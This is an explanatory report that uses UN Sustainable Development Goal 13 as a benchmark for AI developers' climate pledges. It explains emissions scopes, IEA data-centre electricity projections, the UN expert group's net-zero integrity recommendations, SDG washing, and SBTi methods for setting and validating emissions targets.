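# UN Sustainable Development Goal 13 on climate action as a benchmark for AI developers' environmental commitments

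## AI developers, their emissions and how companies count them

In September 2015, the member states of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which they aim to reach by 2030. The goals range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. Goal 13 is to take urgent action against climate change and its impacts. It sets no limit on emissions because the member states were negotiating that separately, in talks that produced the Paris Agreement that December.

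The Paris Agreement is a treaty under which countries aim to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own emissions target and must submit a new one every five years, but the treaty has no penalty for missing a target. The parties also aim to reach a balance in the second half of the century between the greenhouse gases people emit and those they remove, which is the idea behind "net zero". The United States, where Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are based, left the agreement in January 2026.

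Countries are far off track to limit warming to 1.5°C. Evans (2026) reports that the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to the International Energy Agency's latest World Energy Outlook. In the agency's modelling, warming could return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades above that level, reaching 1.7°C.

Both agreements are between governments, and neither sets an emissions limit for Google or OpenAI. AI developers' climate pledges are voluntary, though they take much of their vocabulary from the UN process.

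### Three kinds of developer

An AI developer trains a model by running enormous numbers of calculations over text, images or other data until the model performs well. Each answer the model then gives users takes more computing. Training and use both happen in data centres, which are buildings full of servers and cooling equipment. Who reports the emissions depends largely on who owns the building.

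Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own large fleets of data centres and build their own models in them. The first three also rent computing to others as cloud companies, while Meta built its fleet for its own services. All four publish emissions figures every year.

OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their computing on machines that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other companies own, so they depend on those companies for data about electricity and equipment.

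xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took another route. It set up its own data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and installed gas turbines beside it to get power sooner than the grid could supply it. The boundaries between these business models are loosening: OpenAI, for one, is a partner in Stargate, a programme of very large purpose-built sites.

### Where the emissions arise

The first emissions come from the chip factory. Manufacturers build circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, in clean rooms that run day and night. They do most of this work in Taiwan and South Korea, where fossil fuels generate most of the electricity. They also etch the wafers and clean the equipment with fluorinated gases, some of which trap thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

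Building a data centre also causes emissions, because it takes large amounts of concrete and steel. Cement kilns release carbon dioxide from the limestone as well as from the fuel, and most of the world's steel still comes from furnaces that burn coal.

Once a data center opens, it draws electricity around the clock. Training a large model occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, and running the model then uses electricity for as long as it has customers. Each rack of servers is also drawing more power. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), a refrigerator-sized server rack could have the peak power demand of 65 households by 2027.

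The carbon dioxide emissions from that electricity depend on which power plants generate it. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States in 2030, coal to supply nearly half in China, and renewables to supply around 70% in the European Union. Technology companies are also the largest corporate buyers of renewable power under long-term contracts, as Kauf (2026) showed in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, and they have signed contracts for nuclear power too. Whether such a contract lowers a company's reported emissions depends on whether its accounting method uses the average mix of the local grid or the company's own electricity purchases.

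Data centres burn some of the fuel on site. Nearly every site keeps diesel generators for power cuts and runs them briefly for tests. Gas turbines that supply the main load are a newer and much larger use of fuel. Developers in the United States turn to them because grid connections are slow, and Kauf put the pipeline of such on-site projects there at 47 gigawatts (GW). Much of that may never run, since satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects about 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% extra capacity to cover breakdowns and swings in load. Estadão's *Data centers devem elevar emissões de carbono em 70% até 2030* gives a higher figure of 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to data centres as of August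 2026, close to the capacity of the European Union's whole gas fleet. That total seems to include plants away from the sites, so it does not show how fast the on-site pipeline grew.

### Scopes and the vocabulary of pledges

Most companies count their emissions using the GHG Protocol, a set of accounting rules from two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Emissions are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e. To calculate the total, a company multiplies the mass of each greenhouse gas by that gas's warming effect relative to carbon dioxide, usually over 100 years, and adds up the results. Google reports in CO2e, so refrigerant that leaks from a data centre's cooling system goes into the same total as exhaust from its generators.

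The protocol divides the total into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly, such as the exhaust when Google runs its own diesel generators. Scope 2 comes from the energy a company buys, such as the grid electricity for a Microsoft data centre. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from suppliers to customers, such as those from manufacturing the processors Meta buys from Nvidia.

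For AI developers the scope of a given emission follows from the business model:

| Source of emissions | Company that owns its data centres | Developer that rents computing | Developer with its own site and power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chips and servers | Scope 3 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Constructing the data centre | Scope 3 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Electricity from the grid | Scope 2 | Usually scope 3 | Scope 2 |
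| On-site turbines and backup generators | Scope 1 | Usually scope 3 | Scope 1 |

When Anthropic's model Claude runs in an Amazon data centre, the emissions from the electricity ordinarily count towards Amazon's scope 2 and Anthropic's scope 3. A developer that leases a whole building and runs the servers itself may have to count them in its own scope 2. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol deliberately allows one company's scope 2 to overlap with another's scope 3, so that both have a reason to cut emissions. As a result, adding up different companies' scope 3 totals counts the same tonnes twice. A pledge limited to scopes 1 and 2 would therefore cover most of the running emissions of a company that owns its data centres, but little more than the office emissions of one that rents computing from a cloud provider.

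Companies have used the terms in their climate pledges loosely. "Net zero" means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing enough greenhouse gas from the air to balance the small remainder. Amazon has pledged to reach it by 2040. "Carbon neutral" is a weaker claim because a company can balance its emissions with offsets, which are payments for cuts or removals elsewhere, while its own emissions stay the same or grow. Google described its operations as carbon neutral from 2007 and later gave up the claim. "Carbon negative" means removing more carbon than the company emits, which Microsoft has pledged to do by 2030.

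A target can also be absolute or relative. Google's aim of halving its emissions by 2030 from their 2019 level is absolute because it limits total emissions however much the business grows. A relative target, or intensity target, limits emissions per unit of something, such as revenue or electricity. Amazon, for example, publishes its emissions per dollar of merchandise sold. A target for that ratio would allow total emissions to rise as long as sales rose faster.

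### How much electricity, and how much of it for AI

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. But data centres' consumption grew by 17% that year, compared with 3% worldwide.

In its 2026 update to its study of AI and energy, the International Energy Agency's central projection was that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand. The World Energy Outlook in November gave a slightly higher figure of roughly 1,000 TWh under its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they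 are not yet in force, but leaves out pledges without firm policy behind them. Even if their demand doubles, data centres account for only about a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity demand to 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*. Air conditioning, industry and electric cars also add to demand.

AI accounts for most of the growth within the sector. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Kauf's slides show conventional data centres growing by 40% over the same period. Together with the two totals, 485 and 950 TWh, these growth rates are enough to work out the split:

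| Electricity use | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused (calculated) | about 170 TWh | about 510 TWh |
| Conventional (calculated) | about 315 TWh | about 440 TWh |

By this calculation, AI-focused centres used a little over a third of the sector's electricity in 2025, or 0.6% of the world's, and will use more than half of the sector's in 2030. The growth rates are round numbers, so if "triple" means 2.8 to 3.2 times, the 2025 figure could be between 150 and 190 TWh. The increase of about 340 TWh is close to the November Outlook's figure, which Estadão reports as an extra 350 TWh a year for AI data centres by 2030, more than the United Kingdom uses.

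Kitson reports a 70% increase in the sector's emissions by 2030 while its electricity use doubles, so the average kilowatt-hour becomes about 15% cleaner. An operator that followed this average would meet a target to cut emissions per kilowatt-hour by 15% but miss any target to cut its total emissions. The IEA expects the sector's emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of what the world's power sector will emit by then. These figures imply roughly 175 million tonnes now and 300 million in 2030. The amounts are small on a world scale, but they are rising at a time when, according to Evans, global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025.

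The IEA's figures for data centre emissions are also incomplete. e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, on the IEA's 2025 study, notes that the agency's emissions figure covered the electricity data centres use but not the manufacture of chips, steel and cement. The 2026 figure appears to exclude the same things, since the agency compares it with the electricity sector's emissions.

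### Why the AI share is uncertain

Figures for AI-focused data centres are only a proxy for AI as a whole, because conventional centres run AI models too. Companies that run AI in the same data centres as search, advertising and video seldom publish separate figures for AI. There are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI, and the IEA has asked technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

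Energy use is also hard to forecast because AI is quickly becoming more efficient while its use is quickly shifting towards more energy-intensive tasks. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. A modest shift in what people ask for can therefore outweigh a year of efficiency gains, or the gains can outweigh the shift.

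Turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips are all in short supply, which the IEA thinks makes the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Data-centre construction now also depends on investors' willingness to lend. Announced capacity is a poor guide to electricity use. Estadão puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 GW, which would use about 1,050 TWh if it ran at full power all year. Actual use is roughly half that, partly because operators fill their buildings with servers gradually.

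The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025, sets out a base case and three alternatives, Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, which vary the assumptions about hardware and software efficiency, AI uptake and bottlenecks in energy supply. The base case put data centres' electricity use at 945 TWh in 2030, and the IEA's central figure has changed by only about 6% since. But the range around it is wide. In the 2025 study, emissions from data centres' electricity could rise by as much as 180% by 2035, whereas the 2026 projection has them doubling.

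### Pledges from before the build-out

Amazon made its net-zero pledge in September 2019, and Microsoft promised in January 2020 to become carbon negative. Meta, then called Facebook, pledged in September 2020 to reach net zero across its value chain by 2030, and Google set the same target date in 2021. ChatGPT, which set off the present boom, came out in November 2022. By 2025 the largest technology companies were investing more than $400 billion a year, much of it in data centres, and the IEA expected that figure to rise by another 75% in 2026. The companies expected to grow when they set their targets, but hardly at this rate, and four years remain until 2030. It is an open question whether they can still keep their pledges, and whether doing so would amount to the urgent action called for in Goal 13.

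## What Goal 13 says and what the UN asks of companies

Goal 13 is to "take urgent action to combat climate change and its impacts." UN member states adopted the goal and its five targets in 2015. UN agencies track progress using eight statistics, called indicators. According to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators*, the General Assembly adopted the indicators in July 2017, and the UN Statistical Commission has refined the list every year since.

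### Five targets for governments

The United Nations' *Global Indicator Framework after 2025 review* sets out the targets and indicators side by side. In shortened form, with the wording of 2026, they are:

| Target | What governments agreed to do | What the indicators measure |
|---|---|---|
| 13.1 | Strengthen resilience to climate hazards and natural disasters | Deaths, missing people and people affected per 100,000; countries with a national disaster strategy; share of local governments with a local one |
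| 13.2 | Build climate measures into national policies, strategies and planning | Countries with reports under the Paris Agreement; total greenhouse gas emissions per year |
| 13.3 | Improve education, awareness and institutional capacity on climate change, including early warning | How far national education policies, curricula, teacher education and student assessment cover sustainable development and global citizenship |
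| 13.a | Mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries and get the Green Climate Fund working | Dollars provided and mobilised per year |
| 13.b | Help the least developed countries and small island states plan for climate change | How many of those countries have reports under the Paris Agreement |

The indicators count countries, local governments, people harmed by disasters, dollars of climate finance and national emissions, but none of them measures companies. The only quantity in the five targets is the $100 billion in 13.a. Four of the eight indicators are also used for other goals, such as those on poverty, cities and education.

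The Statistical Commission changed the wording of 13.2.1 and 13.b.1 in March 2026. The old version listed nationally determined contributions (the emissions pledges that countries choose for themselves), long-term strategies, national adaptation plans and adaptation communications. The new version refers to "reports under the Paris Agreement". The United Nations' *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group* (2025) prints the two versions side by side. The new wording also covers the biennial transparency report, in which a country reports its emissions and its progress towards its pledge.

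The change makes the indicator more useful, but it still only counts the reports that countries have submitted, according to UNFCCC's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025). A country that reports rising emissions therefore adds as much to the count as one that reports falling emissions. The highest possible score is now 194 countries, one fewer than before, because the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement.

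Only indicator 13.2.2 deals with emissions directly. Its sheet in UNFCCC's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) defines total emissions as the sum of seven greenhouse gases in CO2 equivalent, with and without emissions from land use. The sheet includes no threshold, base year or deadline for reducing the total, and no method for calculating a world total. The data cover only the countries that submit them, and developing countries usually have figures only for selected years.

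A footnote to Goal 13 acknowledges that the main forum for negotiating the world's response to climate change is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which countries later negotiated the Paris Agreement. Any numerical target for the goal's "urgent action" has to come from the Paris temperature limits and the scientific scenarios for meeting them.

### Where the goal stands in 2026

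The United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* puts world greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at a record 57.7 billion tonnes, 2.3% more than in 2023, and calls current commitments "wholly insufficient" to limit warming to 1.5°C. It also reports that projected warming this century has fallen from 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement to 2.8°C under existing policies.

Progress is easier to see on disasters and climate finance. The death rate from disasters fell by nearly 65% between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024, to 0.75 per 100,000 people a year, though the number of people affected per 100,000 more than doubled. National disaster strategies now exist in 141 countries, up from 56 in 2015. Rich countries first met the $100 billion finance goal in 2022, two years late, and reached $136.7 billion in 2024. They have since promised at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

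There are far fewer statistics on emissions. Each year the UN agencies responsible for the indicators send written accounts of them to the UN Statistics Division, which compiles them. As of 30 April 2026, its *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) had accounts for only the three disaster indicators under Goal 13. The entries for total emissions, Paris Agreement reports, education and climate finance were blank. A blank entry means that the agency sent no text, but data may still exist. The main report, which came out later, has figures for both emissions and finance, though it lists climate action among the areas where fewer than a third of indicators have enough data to show a trend.

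The Secretary-General's annual review, *SG Progress Report 2026*, has a similar gap. Its entry for target 13.2 gives the temperature in 2025 (1.43°C above pre-industrial levels) and describes the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, but gives no emissions total. The chapter on Goal 9, which covers industry and infrastructure, reports the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and industry, which were 37.6 billion tonnes in 2024. The official indicator there is emissions intensity, measured as carbon dioxide per unit of value added.

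The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report is the best source on how far the world is from the Paris limits. The main finding of the 2026 edition, published on 21 October, is that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot. Carbon Brief reported that UNEP estimates 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, about 0.16 billion less than in 2024, but the figures are too uncertain to show whether emissions fell. (UNEP has evidently revised its 2024 figure upwards from the earlier estimate of 57.7 billion.)

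A UN information page, UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), went further in its headline and declared the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable". UNEP's conclusion is narrower. It modelled a "lowest possible" overshoot, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of being back at 1.5°C or lower by 2100. UNEP's summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints, gives the cuts that this would take:

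| Change in world emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-overshoot scenario | −18% | −45% | −69% |
| Countries' new pledges, if they carry them out in full | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% | no figure |

The cuts get steeper over time, averaging about 4% a year to 2030, nearly 8% a year from 2030 to 2035 and 11% a year from 2035 to 2040. A company target that ends in 2030 therefore covers only the period with the smallest annual cuts.

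UNEP also changed how it defines the gap between pledges and the 1.5°C scenario. Under the new definition, the gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes if countries also carry out the pledges that depend on outside help. Under the old definition, which had cuts starting in 2020, it would have been 25 billion. Most of that difference comes from the changed start date rather than from progress. On current pledges, the world is heading for 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), a news report on UNEP's findings.

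### Where companies come in

In paragraph 67 of the 2030 Agenda, the resolution that contains the 17 goals, the member states call on all businesses to apply their creativity and innovation to the problems of sustainable development. The states also undertake to foster a dynamic business sector while protecting labour rights and environmental and health standards. The paragraph thus presents companies mainly as a source of solutions and leaves it to governments to prevent companies from harming the environment, without asking companies to cut emissions.

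Target 12.6, under the goal on responsible consumption and production, is more specific. Governments are to encourage companies, "especially large and transnational companies", to adopt sustainable practices and include sustainability information in their regular reports. The indicator is the number of companies that publish sustainability reports, regardless of whether their emissions rise or fall. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all publish them.

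The UN launched the Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, in 2000. A chief executive signs up to ten principles, three of them on the environment: take a precautionary approach, promote greater environmental responsibility, and encourage environmentally friendly technology. Members must report on their progress each year and can lose their membership if they don't. The principles contain no emissions limit, but the Compact helped found the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate targets against climate scenarios.

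In September 2024, the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. They committed to using digital technologies for environmental sustainability while minimising the harm those technologies do, and to promoting sustainability across the life cycle of equipment and infrastructure. Companies may endorse the compact, but it too has no numerical target that anyone could hold them to.

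The UN came closest to making a numerical demand on AI developers in a July 2025 speech, when Secretary-General António Guterres called on every major technology company to run all its data centres entirely on renewable power by 2030. The call is not binding. Guterres did not specify whether a company could balance its renewable purchases against its consumption over a year or would need clean power in every hour, and the two can differ a great deal. The demand also excludes nuclear power, even though nuclear plants emit hardly any carbon dioxide, and it does not cover emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

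### The expert group's ten recommendations

By 2022 thousands of companies had made net-zero pledges, with no common rules on what a pledge had to contain. In March of that year Guterres appointed the UN High-Level Expert Group, chaired by former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, to address the problem. IISD's *Experts issue guide to prevent net zero greenwashing by non-state actors* quotes a description of it as a "surplus of confusion and deficit of credibility". The group's report, *Integrity Matters* (2022), came out at the COP27 climate conference that November. It covers businesses, financial institutions, cities and regions, and is the UN's most detailed account of what makes a pledge honest. The right-hand column below applies each recommendation to AI developers.

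| Recommendation | What the expert group asks for | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announcing a pledge | A public commitment by the leadership to net zero by 2050 at the latest, with interim targets | Amazon's date of 2040 is early enough, but a distant date is not sufficient by itself |
| 2. Setting targets | Absolute cuts at steps of five years or less, across scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Chips, construction and rented computing all count |
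| 3. Using carbon credits | No credits towards interim targets | A company cannot buy its way to a 2030 cut |
| 4. Transition plan | A public plan with regular updates and yearly progress reports | The plan has to explain how data centres can grow while emissions fall |
| 5. Fossil fuels | Targets for ending fossil fuel use, with funding for renewables | On-site gas turbines need an end date |
| 6. Lobbying | Lobbying in line with the pledge, including through trade associations | Developers should disclose their memberships and press or leave groups that oppose climate policy |
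| 7. People and nature | An end to deforestation in operations and supply chains | More relevant to Amazon's shops than to computing |
| 8. Transparency | Yearly, comparable public data with independent checks | A developer that publishes no emissions figures fails |
| 9. Just transition | More investment in developing countries' move to clean energy | Mainly for banks, investors and development lenders |
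| 10. Regulation | Binding rules, starting with large corporate emitters | For governments to act on |

The interim targets matter most for companies whose emissions are growing. Without them, a company can expand for twenty years and still say it is on course for 2040 or 2050. The group asked for targets for 2025, 2030 and 2035, in line with scenarios in which world emissions roughly halve by 2030. It preferred absolute targets but allowed relative ones alongside them where appropriate.

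Full coverage of the value chain matters most for a developer that rents its computing, because its scope 1 and 2 emissions cover little beyond its offices. Under the second recommendation, it would also have to cut the emissions of its cloud providers and their chip suppliers. It does not own these companies' facilities and may not have their emissions data, but it chooses whom to buy from.

The group allows companies to buy good carbon credits as an extra contribution to climate protection, but not to count them toward interim targets. If a company's last remaining emissions come from fossil fuels, the removals that balance them must be permanent. Under these rules, Microsoft's purchases of carbon removal can help it reach net zero eventually, but they cannot replace emissions cuts before then.

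The report's best-known line is that nobody can claim to be net zero while investing in new fossil fuel supply, as Down To Earth's *Non-state actors can't destroy the environment yet claim to be net zero* (2022) reported at the launch. "Supply" here means things like coal mines and gas fields, so the line doesn't cover a gas turbine beside a data centre, which burns fuel. The broader requirement to end the use of fossil fuels does cover it, and is the one that matters for developers building gas plants in the United States.

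Public reporting lets outsiders check the other conditions. The group wanted companies to publish their emissions every year, including the baseline, in a common format that allows comparison, and to have a third party verify the figures. Lobbying belongs in the same public record because a company can cut its own emissions and still pay a trade association to oppose laws that would cut everyone else's.

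### Three readings of the benchmark

These documents support at least three methods of judging an AI developer against Goal 13, and the methods can give opposite results for the same company.

On a literal reading, only governments can meet or miss Goal 13. Google cannot breach target 13.2, for example, because the target is to integrate climate measures into national policies, which only governments make. On this reading, the UN asks companies only to apply their creativity to sustainable development and to report on sustainability.

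The company-level test is stricter. To pass, a company must cut its absolute emissions in line with 1.5°C and meet the expert group's conditions for an honest net-zero pledge. The test is a stand-in for the goal, based on the idea that "urgent action" by a company should resemble what the whole world has to do. A company with fast-growing emissions fails even if all its products are useful.

A third reading, contribution to the goal's aims, suits AI companies best. Goal 13 covers the impacts of climate change as well as its causes, and target 13.3 includes early warning. An AI model that forecasts floods or storms can therefore serve the goal directly, even though it cuts no emissions. The UN Statistics Division credits early warning systems and other preparedness with saving lives, but only just over 60% of countries report having an early warning system. However, this reading sets no minimum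 contribution, and there is no agreed way to compare people warned of a flood with tonnes of carbon dioxide. A company can therefore always point to some contribution, and nobody can show that it was too small.

UNEP's 2026 findings complicate the company-level test. The expert group tied its conditions to scenarios with no or limited overshoot of 1.5°C, and UNEP has now concluded that the world has missed the chance to follow one. The test could switch to the new scenario, with its 18% cut between 2025 and 2030, but the choice makes a large difference for a company that has grown quickly. Suppose a company emitted 10 million tonnes in 2019 and 16 million in 2025. Halving its 2019 emissions would bring it to 5 million tonnes in 2030, while an 18% cut from 2025 would bring it to 13.1 million, more than it emitted in 2019.

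If a company's emissions have grown, a later base year lets it measure its cuts from a higher level. The older standard is fairer for pledges made between 2019 and 2021, since that is what "in line with 1.5°C" meant at the time. The newer scenario is still useful as a minimum, because a company whose emissions are not falling even from their 2025 level is not on track by either measure.

### Is it a category mistake to judge companies by a goal for states?

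A company could object that the test should not be applied to a single company. Goal 13 is a set of promises by governments about things they control, such as national plans, schools and aid. The cuts in UNEP's scenario are averages across all human activity, so emissions from some activities will have to fall faster while others can grow, and no treaty has assigned Meta a share. A company's emissions can also rise because of a change that lowers the world's. If a thousand firms shut down inefficient server rooms and rent machines from Microsoft instead, Microsoft's emissions go up while total emissions go down.

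Young companies can also object to the 2019 baseline. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had no emissions in 2019, so a rule that it must halve them would allow it none. The member states also never voted on the conditions, which come from an expert group that the Secretary-General chose.

The objection is right about the literal text of Goal 13, and no one can fairly accuse a company of violating it. The objection is weaker against the company-level test, because companies brought much of that standard on themselves. A company that borrows "net zero" or "1.5°C" from the UN talks for its pledge invites comparison with what the terms mean there. Company emissions also count toward national totals, so the exhaust from xAI's turbines in Memphis is part of the United States' total.

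Governments also have not set the limits that this objection relies on. The OECD found that legally binding national net-zero pledges cover only 17.7% of global emissions, and that climate action across the countries it tracks grew by just 1% in 2024. Obeying the law might be enough if every state had set firm limits, but where a state has set none, a voluntary pledge may be the only limit a company has.

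The remaining problem is how to divide emissions cuts among companies. The SBTi does this by dividing up a global pathway, but its answers are open to dispute. Microsoft's server-room argument may be correct in a given case, but it needs evidence of what the customers would have emitted otherwise, and explaining a rise in emissions doesn't make it a cut. The expert group's other conditions matter more for a company with no meaningful base year, since Anthropic can publish its emissions, disclose its lobbying and choose cleaner suppliers however new it is. A developer that has never promised net zero can also fail the test without breaking a promise, which may be worse for the climate than missing a target.

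### SDG washing

Companies can easily put the bright icons of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in a report. Critics speak of "SDG washing" when a company uses the goals to look better than its record, usually by mentioning only the favorable parts, though every statement in the report may be true.

Goal 13 is so broad that companies can easily report on it selectively. Suppose a developer funds a flood-warning project, trains its staff in climate science and buys some renewable power, while its total emissions rise by half. It can link the flood project to early warning and the training to education, and put the Goal 13 icon beside all three activities. Its report may also include the rise in emissions, but in a table near the end and without the icon. When a company cites the goal instead of a particular target, it is harder to notice that target 13.3 is about national capacity,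 or that the goal's only emissions indicator measures total emissions.

There is good evidence that companies generally cite the goals loosely. *SDG Challenge 2019*, by the accounting firm PwC, reviewed reports from more than 1,000 companies and found that 72% mentioned the goals, but only 14% mentioned specific targets and 1% gave figures for their progress towards them. *Organizations' engagement with sustainable development goals* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Urbieta and Boiral, 2022) studied 1,370 sustainability reports from 97 countries and found that most organisations engaged with the goals only superficially. The goals have had limited effect on governments too. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 3,000 studies and concluded that the goals had mostly changed how people talk about policy, and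 had seldom changed laws or budgets.

None of these studies is specifically about AI developers, and a loose reference to the goals doesn't prove that a company intends to mislead. Many companies cite the goals because investors expect it or because a reporting template has a space for them. Some of the work they link to the goals is also worthwhile. Google's charitable arm has run a programme called AI for the Global Goals, which funds outside organisations to apply AI to the goals. The money may do a lot of good, but it doesn't change how much Google's data centres emit.

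In a 2018 guide, the UN Global Compact and the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for sustainability reports, advised companies to choose the goals and targets where their business has its largest effects on people and the environment, rather than the easiest ones. For a company that runs data centres, those effects would include its emissions, so a report that followed the advice would put total emissions, the base year and the trend next to the Goal 13 icon.

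## How a company's emissions target is calculated and validated

A company's published total emissions, base year and trend show whether its emissions are falling, but readers also need to know how fast they should fall. The 2023 synthesis report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gives figures for the world as a whole. In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot, the median fall in greenhouse gas emissions from their 2019 level is about 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035. For 2030, most of the scenarios lie between 34% and 60%. UNEP has since concluded that the world can no longer follow such a path, but it still could when Google, Microsoft and Meta set their 2030 targets.

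### From a global total to one company's share

Scientists can estimate the total because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. This also means that many ways of dividing the total would have the same effect, so scientists cannot calculate Google's share. Choosing a division means deciding who should bear the cost of cutting emissions.

The simplest way to set targets is to give every company the same percentage cut. Another is to give each industry its own path, since steelmakers cannot cut as quickly as power companies. In 2012 the climate scholar Jørgen Randers proposed instead that every company cut its emissions per dollar of value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) by 5% a year. He calculated that this would halve world emissions by 2050 if the world economy kept growing by 3.5% a year.

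Randers's rule lets the fastest-growing companies increase their emissions the most. A developer whose value added grew by 50% a year could follow it and still raise its emissions by more than 40% a year. Global emissions would stay on target only if other companies grew slowly enough to offset that increase.

### The absolute contraction method

The SBTi built its main method, absolute contraction, on equal percentage cuts. For a target with a 2020 base year, the minimum is:

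Target = base-year emissions × (1 − 0.042 × number of years)

A company that emitted 10 million tonnes (Mt) in 2020 would therefore have a limit of 10 × (1 − 0.42) = 5.8 Mt in 2030. The 42% cut is close to the IPCC's 43% for the world. The annual 4.2% cut is always a share of base-year emissions, so the company has to cut 0.42 Mt every year. This gets harder as emissions shrink, and in the last year 0.42 Mt is nearly 7% of what remains.

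Suppose that by 2030 the company triples its output and halves its emissions per unit of output. It would then emit 10 × 3 × 0.5 = 15 Mt. This would meet a target of cutting emissions intensity by 50%, but it is more than two and a half times the absolute limit of 5.8 Mt. To triple its output and stay within that limit, the company would have to cut its emissions per unit by 81%.

The SBTi used to accept targets much like this one for scope 3 emissions. A company could promise to cut emissions per unit of output or value added by 7% a year, or 52% over ten years. Any company growing by more than about 7.5% a year could keep that promise while its emissions rose. The SBTi dropped the method from Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, published in June 2026. According to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), it did so because there were no science-based pathways for such ratios.

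### Sector pathways

Some intensity targets do come from an emissions pathway. Krabbe and colleagues set out the method in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015. They divided the emissions that a global energy scenario allows an industry each year by the industry's expected output. The resulting figure for emissions per tonne of steel or cement falls over time, and each company has to move towards the industry's level by 2050.

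Suppose the steel industry emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel today and has to reach 1.2 in 2030 and 0.2 in 2050. A mill that starts at 3 tonnes would have to reach about 1.8 by 2030, and one that starts at 1 would have to reach about 0.6. The dirtier mill has to cut more than three times as much per tonne of steel. In the original method, a company that gains market share also has to cut faster.

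A sector pathway keeps total emissions within the limit only if the industry's output grows as forecast. Output forecasts are reasonably steady for steel but not for AI. Computing also lacks an obvious unit of output. Because AI's efficiency has been improving about tenfold a year, a developer could meet a target of halving emissions per task in about four months without reducing its total emissions.

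The only pathway for data centres predates the AI boom. The International Telecommunication Union, working with the SBTi and industry groups, published it in 2020, and it would have data-centre operators cut their emissions by at least 53% between 2020 and 2030. More recent work on standards has focused on other sectors. *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026), an analysis for the research group NewClimate Institute, lists the sector standards that the SBTi was writing, revising or planning in June 2026, which cover cars, power, land use, buildings, finance, and oil and gas.

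### Past polluters and growing firms

Critics often say that equal percentage cuts favour the companies that polluted most in the past. For example, two cloud companies might do the same amount of computing in 2020, with one emitting 10 Mt and the other only 2 Mt because it bought efficient equipment early. A 42% cut would limit them to 5.8 Mt and 1.16 Mt. The first company would still be allowed to emit five times as much for the same service, and it probably has cheaper cuts left to make.

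If the cleaner company wins half of its rival's customers, its emissions rise to 3 Mt and the rival's fall to 5 Mt. The cleaner company then misses its target, even though total emissions drop by a third, from 12 Mt to 8 Mt, and the rival meets its own target by losing business.

The main argument for equal cuts is that if every company cuts by 42%, the total falls by 42%, and nobody has to forecast who will grow. If a growing company gets a larger share, some other company has to accept a smaller one, and nobody has the authority to enforce that. Giving growing companies a larger share isn't always fair either. Fast-growing technology companies are among the richest in the world, so by ability to pay they should cut more than average. For a similar reason, SBTi (2026) recommends in V2.0 that companies from high-income countries reach net zero well before 2050.

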